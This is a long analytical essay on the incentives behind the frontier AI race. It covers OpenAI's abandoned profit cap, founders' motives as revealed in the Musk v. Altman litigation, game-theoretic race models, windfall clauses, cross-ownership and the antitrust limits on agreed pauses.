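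This reasoning mattered most when the developers were small. A hundredfold return on OpenAI's current valuation would make the company worth $125 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, so nobody who buys now can sensibly expect one. The new owners also include ordinary savers. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) explains that Anthropic's shares will almost certainly enter Americans' retirement accounts through index funds, which buy shares in every large company on a list. These funds own shares in several rival developers, and their savers, like other diversified shareholders, have good reason to fear a catastrophe. But an index fund's managers can't sell a company's shares because they dislike its plans, and most savers don't know what those plans are.

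### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once limited what its investors could earn. It began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a company that could take outside money but could pay its first investors no more than 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI said that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, but that if it succeeded, it might create far more wealth than it owed its investors, and that the excess should benefit everyone.

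In effect, the cap made the abundance argument's condition about wealth a term of the contract, since gains beyond the limit were worth nothing to the investor. Given a choice between a certain 100-fold return and a 50% chance of a 1,000-fold return, an ordinary investor prefers the gamble, which returns 500 times the investment on average. An investor capped at 100-fold prefers the certain return, because the gamble now returns only 50 times the investment on average. But the cap was so high that it didn't affect smaller gambles, so the same investor would still give up a certain 10-fold return for a 20% chance of a 100-fold one.

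The cap had already weakened before OpenAI abolished it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in less than four years.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for removing the cap. In December 2024 it said it needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025 Altman added that a cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong ones. Investors could also press OpenAI to restructure. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could reduce its planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't done so by the end of 2025.

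OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if its value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board.

Opponents, including former employees, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that if profits became very large, which was the case the cap was designed for, investors would receive wealth that OpenAI had promised to the public. Supporters could reply that the foundation gained a large stake immediately instead of a claim that might never pay anything.

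Both sides have a point, because which arrangement is better for the foundation depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits had capped payments to investors and staff at $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap but now gets $260 billion from its 26% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the cap but now gets $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares bring. The foundation receives the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout is about $1.35 trillion. The change therefore helps the foundation if OpenAI is moderately successful, but if abundance arrives, the foundation loses most of the money it would have received under the cap.

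Altman's argument about competition is hard to reconcile with investors' demands to remove the cap. If many companies will share the market, OpenAI's profits should seldom reach the cap, and investors lose little by keeping it. Their insistence suggests that they thought an extreme success was likely enough for the cap to matter, though some probably just wanted a simpler structure that would make it easier to list the shares.

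### Whether investors push for speed

In a 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a pause was impossible, partly because he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against" him when he proposed even slight restraint. But he named no investor, and a chief executive who doesn't intend to pause has reason to say that others would prevent a pause.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after Microsoft and other investors pressed for his reinstatement and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused him of a lack of candour rather than of moving too fast, so the episode is better evidence of investors' power than of their views on safety.

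Companies also adjust what they tell investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that on 1 June 2026 Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares, and three days later its research institute argued that the world should keep the option of pausing frontier AI. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that Anthropic does not intend to limit the pace of development on its own. That suggests its leaders expect investors to dislike costly restraint, though lawyers have many reasons to write prospectuses cautiously.

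The need for revenue has changed OpenAI's behaviour at least once. Altman had called advertising in ChatGPT a last resort, but OpenAI introduced it in February 2026, as Landymore reports. OpenAI's leaders probably face similar pressure when a safety test threatens to delay a product.

There is some evidence on the other side. According to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026), Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. He said it was a bad time to do so, with "everything happening with safety", and that the company felt no pressure. OpenAI's losses would also have been a good reason to wait. Still, a company that can raise $15 billion privately has some freedom to choose when to list.

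### Why investors might want caution

An accident could cost shareholders far more than a delay. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the risks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that investors were worried about regulation as well as spending and debt, and that the Democrats' gains in the November elections had increased fears of restrictions on data centres. Even investors who ignored the harm to everyone else would have reason to prevent a serious accident if it made strict regulation more likely.

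But each company bears the burden of its own caution alone, while all of them suffer if one company's accident brings new rules. Caution can also hurt a company politically. Anthropic tells investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which means their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer for the company even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.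 By the same reasoning, they could delay a profitable model because it was dangerous.

The law permits such a decision but does little to require it. A public benefit is much harder to measure than a profit, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the two. Shareholders generally dislike the arrangement because it gives the board more power, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of it. A lower price would also lower the profit target.

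Anthropic has added protections of its own. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company formed by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote out management for missing a profit target. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' pay.

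Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who could make the company miss its revenue target. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates similar risks anyway. Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch and set that money aside. Anthropic has the cash to do this. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so the decision to give up profit for safety rests largely with the founders.

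## What founders want besides money

Founders who can overrule their shareholders can decide what their company races for, and some want things that more wealth cannot provide. Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that people had at least four motives: to become rich, to build advanced AI first, to decide how it shapes the future, and to keep it away from anyone they trusted less.

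### Wealth, rank and control

In September 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, asked in his private notes: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A judge later quoted the note, according to Fortune's *Vinod Khosla says Elon Musk wanted to be OpenAI CEO* (2026). Abundance makes such a target easy to meet. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, $1 billion is 0.08% of the company, so more than a thousand people could each have $1 billion. Drexler's argument therefore works roughly as he intended for personal wealth.

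The prospect of abundance does less to ease racing among founders who want to be first, because only one company can be the first to build AGI. Abundance can still create other chances to be first, since AI may make it possible to cure many diseases and prove many theorems. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, already shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins.

Control is even harder to multiply. If every share in a company with 100 voting shares becomes a thousand times more valuable, all the owners get richer, but only one can hold a majority. The same is true of any decision that binds everyone, such as who may give orders to an army of robots. Growth may even make people fight harder over such decisions, because whoever makes them controls more.

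A founder who wants to keep AI out of worse hands also cares about who decides, since a loser who is a thousand times richer may still have to obey the winner. But this founder does not need to hold the power personally. Rules that stopped anyone from dominating would satisfy everyone who fears domination, but not those who want to dominate.

### The quarrel over control of OpenAI

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep AI out of the wrong hands. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk later testified that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for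 caring more about humans than about AI.

They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that year, with Musk as its largest donor. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI was a party to the dispute and chose which emails to include, but it printed several of the most important ones at length.

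Musk wanted more than half of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, he expected to have 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied for himself and Brockman, warning Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but they did not want to make it possible for Musk either. They also could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so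 much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns had influenced them, and that they had not pressed Musk about control earlier because "we thought that our equity is good enough". The abundance argument therefore held for money, since they were content with a minority share of something they expected to be very valuable, but the deal failed over control. They offered to give up their equity if that would keep Musk involved. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board the following February.

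Musk also had a use for the money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that he wanted to build up $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. His fortune passed that figure in 2020, yet he founded xAI three years later. At the trial, he gave other reasons for seeking a majority. According to The Verge's *More discussion of who would own OpenAI* (2026), he said he was providing most of the capital and "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction".

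### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. At the trial, which began in April 2026, each side told the jury that it was working for humanity and that the other had wanted control, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Brockman testified that Musk had said people needed to know he was in charge, which matches the 2017 email.

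Altman testified that Musk had promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Altman is an opponent recalling a conversation from nine years earlier, so the wording may not be exact.

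Musk told the court that people building AGI should not have to create financial returns, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found it ironic that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reports her remark that some people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands either.

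Musk asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Those requests fit a dispute over control better than one over money, though weakening OpenAI would also have helped xAI.

On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge said substantial evidence supported that finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced the next day that he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. The verdict therefore includes no finding on whether OpenAI's founders broke their promises and is no evidence about anyone's motives.

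### What five leaders say about abundance and control

The heads of the leading AI companies all talk about abundance. Altman wrote in 2025 that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Hassabis talks about "radical abundance" and Musk about a "universal high income". Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects growth so fast that the main challenge will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

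Mark Zuckerberg also expects abundance but objects to one way of providing it. In a public letter in July 2025, he wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and let humanity "live on a dole of its output". He proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence instead. Meta would benefit from supplying it, but the objection still makes sense, because people who are well provided for may mind who is in charge.

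In a single essay, Amodei predicts both very fast growth and conditions that favour "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". He would share the wealth through taxes and perhaps a basic income, but he would restrain power through law, for example by requiring autonomous weapons to answer to courts and elected officials. He doesn't suggest that growth will remove the danger of a seizure of power. In another essay, from January 2026, he named AI companies among those who might seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. Anthropic builds such a dangerous technology because it believes that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier.

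In April 2026, Altman wrote that the idea of being the one to control AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody controls it.

Musk has expressed a wish for control repeatedly over many years. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build a good AI. In 2024 he said that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes, the same fraction he had named at OpenAI. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. He has also mentioned curiosity. In July 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

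Hassabis seems the most reluctant of the five. He told The Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and used it on problems such as cancer. Yet Google rushed to release its own chatbot after ChatGPT appeared. His case suggests that competition can push a leader to race even when he doesn't want to.

### Racing so that someone worse does not win

A safety-minded company can argue for racing on the grounds that somebody will build very powerful AI soon anyway, and that the first to build it will have great influence over whether it is safe and how people use it. The company can add that it would be more careful than the likely winner, so it should try to win even if that speeds everyone up a little.

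Sutskever's July 2017 plan followed this reasoning. He wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage" to be in the business of building safe AGI. With enough money, he argued, it would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

The argument is sound if its premises are true. A careful company at the frontier can do some good without winning, by studying the most capable models and setting an example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months.

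The weakest premise is a company's judgment of how careful it is. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on track to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years, but nearly nine years later nobody has solved it.

Two companies can both hold that opinion. Suppose each cares only about whether AI turns out well, not about profit. Each thinks the chance of a good outcome is 90% if it wins and 50% if its rival wins, provided that the winner worked carefully. If the winner raced, each of these chances is 10 percentage points lower. If both companies behave the same way, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one races, it has an 80% chance. The table shows either company's estimate of the chance of a good outcome.

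| | Rival works carefully | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company works carefully | 70% | 50% |
| Company races | 74% | 60% |

If the company races and its rival doesn't, for example, the company's chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race. Each then has a 60% chance of a good outcome, although both could have had 70% by working carefully. These percentages would stay the same even if good AI became a thousand times more valuable.

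The two companies can't both be right about which is safer. If careful work by either would succeed 70% of the time, it makes no difference who wins, and they have given up 10 percentage points for nothing. Mistakes of this kind are common. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of the American drivers rated themselves safer than the median driver in their group. People who found an AI company because they distrust the existing ones are probably more confident than most.

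The argument has also brought more companies into the race. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and others who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk then founded xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Each founder may have been right about the company they were reacting to. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, additional teams make a disaster more likely, so a new company has to be enough safer than its rivals to outweigh the added risk.

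### Whether a rival's victory could be acceptable

The result in this example depends on how little the companies trust each other. Suppose each company gives a careful rival a 70% chance of a good outcome instead of 50%, while still giving itself 90%. If both work carefully, each expects a good outcome 80% of the time. Racing alone would lower this to 78%, so neither has reason to race first. This holds as long as each gives a careful rival more than about a 63% chance. Above about 83%, a company should work carefully even if its rival races. Founders can therefore think their rivals are less safe than themselves and still have no reason to race first, as long as the difference is fairly small.

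Shared values could narrow the difference. Brockman also wrote in his 2018 email, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes his earlier hope for "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". OpenAI later relied on the same idea when it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead.

Personal history makes it harder for founders to think well of their rivals. Bloomberg Government reports that Musk has called Altman a liar and a swindler, and that Altman has said Musk probably acts from insecurity. The two had worked together for years, and Sutskever and Brockman came to distrust Musk's intentions through negotiating with him directly. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's character, such as outside inspections, might do more to improve a founder's opinion of a rival.

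### What giving money away shows

All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes. Altman says his only stake in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. These facts support Drexler's point about personal consumption. A founder with $20 billion who gives away 80% still has $4 billion, and evidently doesn't expect to need the rest. But the Giving Pledge is not legally binding, and signers give up nothing until they donate.

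A sincere donor may also be more willing to gamble than a selfish billionaire. If saving a life costs $5,000, the first $1 billion saves 200,000 people, and the second saves nearly as many. This makes the donor almost risk-neutral, like the company in the earlier example that accepted a 44% risk of failure for 90% of the total. Abundance could still make this donor less willing to gamble if it reached everyone, because fewer poor people would be left to help.

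A founder can give away money without giving up power. In 2016 Facebook proposed issuing non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could donate most of his wealth and still control the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, saying its share price had risen enough for him to do both without the new shares. Altman has led one of the fastest companies in the race without a direct stake in it, which would be hard to explain if money were the main motive.

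### What can restrain a founder

Boards, colleagues and courts can limit what founders do, and in 2017 Musk's co-founders stopped him from taking control of OpenAI. They could because the new company did not yet exist and he needed them to build it. They did not expect such a check to last. When Musk argued that their greatest power was their freedom to leave, they replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual.

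Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 partly support them. According to Bloomberg Government, former directors testified that they removed him partly because he resisted the board's oversight. Although employees can restrain a founder, they protected Altman in this case.

Outsiders have little legal influence over a founder's motives. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune that a donor who dislikes what a charity does with a gift can generally only stop giving, unless the charity lied to get the gift. Musk could afford to test that exception in court, but he lost because he sued too late.

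### How far to believe what founders say

Public statements about motives are weak evidence, because a founder who wants power and a founder who fears its misuse would both claim to fear its misuse. Private notes are better, since the writer probably didn't expect a jury to read them, but both sides in the lawsuit chose which parts to publish. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's admission that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI answered with a longer extract, in which Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. The longer extract shows that Brockman had several motives, including wanting to show Musk that he and his colleagues could raise money better than Musk could. Brockman may have been sincere when he testified that the mission always came first, but his testimony may leave out some of his other motives.

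People's motives show more clearly in what they repeatedly ask for or give up. Musk asked for a quarter of the control at two companies, seven years apart, which is good evidence that he either values control in itself or trusts nobody else with it. Both motives would lead him to act the same way while he is racing. If a rival he considered safe were about to win, he would still object only if he wanted control for its own sake.

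Anthropic also gave up a chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI did. It had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

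## Arrangements that give a company a stake in its rivals' success

Anthropic earned nothing from ChatGPT's success after holding back its own chatbot. If it had owned part of OpenAI, waiting would have cost it less. Several proposals rely on the idea that companies have less to race for when the one that comes second also gains from the leader's success.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $100, and each values a dollar of its rival's profit at w dollars of its own. Coming first is worth $100 to a lab and coming second is worth w × $100, so it gains (1 − w) × $100 by winning. That gain is $75 if w is 0.25 and falls to zero if w is 1, when the lab doesn't care who wins.

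The less a company loses by hurrying, the larger its stake w in a rival has to be to stop it. In an earlier example, a company could raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to 60% by cutting back on testing, with a loss equivalent to 3. If the prize is 100, the extra chance is worth 10 × (1 − w), so the company stops cutting back only if w is at least 0.7. If the loss were 8, a w of 0.2 would be enough. A small stake in a rival therefore restrains only a company that already had little reason to hurry.

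It also matters who receives the money. If the winner pays 35 to the runner-up, the winner has 65 and the runner-up has 35, so the gap is 30, the same as when w is 0.7. If the winner gives the money to charity instead, it has to give away 70 to narrow the gap to 30.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is an advance commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs to it. The money would go to good causes, so a rival would get nothing directly. The payments would work like an income tax, with bands that depend on the size of the world economy.

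| Profit as a share of world product | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

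Signing such a clause costs little while a windfall is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching that profit, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think American law would allow a company to sign, because courts judge a company's decision by what it could expect at the time. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and later brought him more than $5 billion.

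The clause takes effect only when one company's profits become large relative to everyone else's income. With world product at about $125 trillion, a company owes nothing until its yearly profit exceeds $125 billion. In the main example above, Anthropic could reach the $106 billion that its shareholders need by 2031 without owing anything. General abundance would not trigger the clause either. If AI profits and the world economy both grew a thousandfold, each company would stay in the same band.

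Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether such a promise would make a race safer. They added two variables to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity measures how bad it is to lose, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The first variable, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner pledges to donate. The second, "donation enmity" or d, measures on the same scale how bad it is for the money to go to good causes. If d is 0.4, a company values a donated dollar at 60 cents of its own profit.

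Winner and loser value the donated money equally, so they compete only over the rest. The companies behave as if their enmity were multiplied by (1 − τ) / (1 − τd), and they invest more in safety. The table applies the model's equations to two companies with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum skill of 2 and a donation enmity of 0.4. The companies sign before anyone's skill is known, then learn it before choosing how safe to be.

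| Share of the prize pledged | Probability of disaster | Expected payoff of each company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 90% | 3.9% | 0.591 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

In the model, a 10% pledge, about what O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes from a $5 trillion profit, hardly changes the danger and leaves the companies slightly worse off. Pledging everything removes the danger and leaves them better off, because they value the added safety more than the profit they give up. These results support a much stronger clause than the original one.

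Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Two companies gain from pledging everything if donation enmity is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

The clause doesn't help in two situations. If companies think donating the money is as bad as a disaster, the clause has no effect on safety, and they lose by signing. If the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution and still win, it has no reason to sign. A leader with a smaller advantage may still agree late in the race. For example, if it would otherwise choose a safety level of 50%, its expected payoff would be 0.5. With a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% would make full safety its best choice and raise its payoff to 0.75.

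Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would seldom want to abandon the clause partway through the race, but the temptation is greatest afterwards, when the winner has already benefited from the safer competition and would save a fortune by breaking its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, creative accounting and open refusal to pay. A company could also spend its windfall on more computing, so that it never appears as profit. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and the company gave it up to meet investors' demands years before it would have cost them anything.

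Getting everyone to sign is also hard. In the model, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company is bound alone, but this lets a single newcomer or foreign developer block it. A tax would bind companies whether or not they agreed, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall. But they argue that a clause needs only the consent of companies, not a political majority, and can send money across borders more easily than most taxes.

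### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This arrangement involves no payments between companies. OpenAI would give up its own attempt and count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else succeed. In effect, it promised to set w at 1 for a careful rival. If the leader believed the promise, it could spend more time on testing without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it.

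But OpenAI's investors and staff would own no part of the project they were helping, so w would still be close to 0 for them. They would have good reason to resist keeping the promise when the time came, or to make sure that OpenAI finished first. An exchange of shares would have made the promise easier to keep.

It is unclear whether the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out a new list that omits it, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving this one out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, so OpenAI had not openly withdrawn the promise.

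Some people think OpenAI should already have stopped competing. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an argument that Anthropic's safety-focused culture makes it the kind of project OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is no closer to AGI than it is, or that a company which does not intend to slow down unilaterally isn't careful enough. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that the charter contains no measurable criteria for "safety-conscious" or for "close". OpenAI would also decide whether a rival qualifies, so it can avoid the obligation by deciding that none does.

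### Shared ownership

A company that owns shares in a rival gains whenever the rival does well, so no one has to decide who deserves help. Several large technology companies own parts of AI labs, and some have invested in more than one. Funding rounds have changed the size of these stakes over time.

| Investor | In Anthropic | In OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 14% of the shares, early 2025 | None |
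| Amazon | $8 billion by late 2024 | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025 | About 27% of the shares, October 2025 |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025 | $30 billion, announced February 2026 |

A 14% stake gives Google a w of about 0.14 towards Anthropic. In the example at the start, the extra chance of finishing first is then worth 8.6 to Google instead of 10, so Google still does better by cutting back on testing to save time. Anthropic owns no comparable part of Google, so it loses just as much as before if Google wins. Two labs that each owned a large part of the other would have a better reason to be patient, but the largest stakes are those that technology companies hold in labs.

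Outside shareholders could have a stronger effect. Investors in an index fund that owns equal parts of two labs earn the same whichever lab wins, so they would prefer that neither took risks to get ahead. Economists have long studied whether such common ownership softens competition. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) calculated how much weight large American companies would give one another's profits if managers served their shareholders' whole portfolios. The average rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. A weight of 0.7 would be just enough to stop the company in the example from cutting corners, if managers really behaved this way.

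Economists disagree about whether common ownership of rival companies raises prices. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found that it made American air fares 3% to 7% higher. They used a 2009 merger of two fund managers, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and traced the correlation between common ownership and fares to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines. Backus and his co-authors studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies serving common owners.

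It is also unclear how an index fund would influence managers, since it rarely tells a company what to charge or when to launch a product. One suggestion is that funds may do so through pay, by approving contracts that reward managers less for beating their rivals.

Research on drug development is closer to the AI case. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied start-ups that shared a venture capital investor. When one start-up pulled ahead, the investor tended to hold back the other's competing project, for instance by withholding money. Venture investors sit on boards and decide on funding, so they can act on a shared interest more easily than index funds can. However, the founders of the leading AI labs have mostly kept control from investors, and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes.

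Even an influential common owner might not want less research. López and Vives (2019) showed in a theoretical model that companies which care about one another's profits do less research when they can keep their discoveries to themselves, but can do more when discoveries spread quickly to rivals, as AI discoveries seem to. Nvidia and the cloud companies also earn money by selling chips and computing to the labs. A slowdown would protect their shares in the labs from a catastrophe but immediately reduce their sales, so they might not support one.

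In November 2024, Britain's competition authority concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. The same month, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, but dropped the request in March 2025. These decisions left the stakes in place but made it risky for an investor to use them to coordinate the labs.

### Mergers

A merger sets w to 1 between the merging companies and removes a competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from three teams to two lowers the probability of disaster from 67% to 50% when enmity and maximum skill are both 1 and no team's skill is known. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and he declined.

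In practice, a merger pays the owners of the company being bought, and the only condition is that both sides agree. They may not want to, because merging can reduce their combined earnings. In the earlier market of three equal companies, each earned 564 before training costs. If two of them merged, the market would have two equal companies earning 1,003 each, which is less than the 1,128 the merging pair earned in total as separate companies. But the merged company could save money by training one model instead of two. If training a model costs 400, the merger raises the pair's combined profit from 328 to 603. Users would be worse off, because their share of the possible gain would fall from 56% to 44%.

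American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The authorities presume harm when a merger raises the index of market concentration by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If two of three equal-sized companies merged, the index would rise from 3,333 to 5,556, so regulators would almost certainly challenge a merger of two leading labs. A company can try to get the same result without buying its rival. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but cleared it.

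### What competition law forbids

Labs could stay separate and agree to go more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing their benefits with their harm to competition. But they treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification.

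Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreed pause could be illegal in itself, because competitors who agree to stop developing products are limiting output. There is little legal risk if each lab decides alone to pause after a model fails a safety test, because there is no agreement. If each lab signs a separate contract with an independent auditor who can order pauses, it has a better defence than under a formal pact, though one lab's failed test still stops another's work. A formal pact is the riskiest because the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause hold also prove that an agreement exists.

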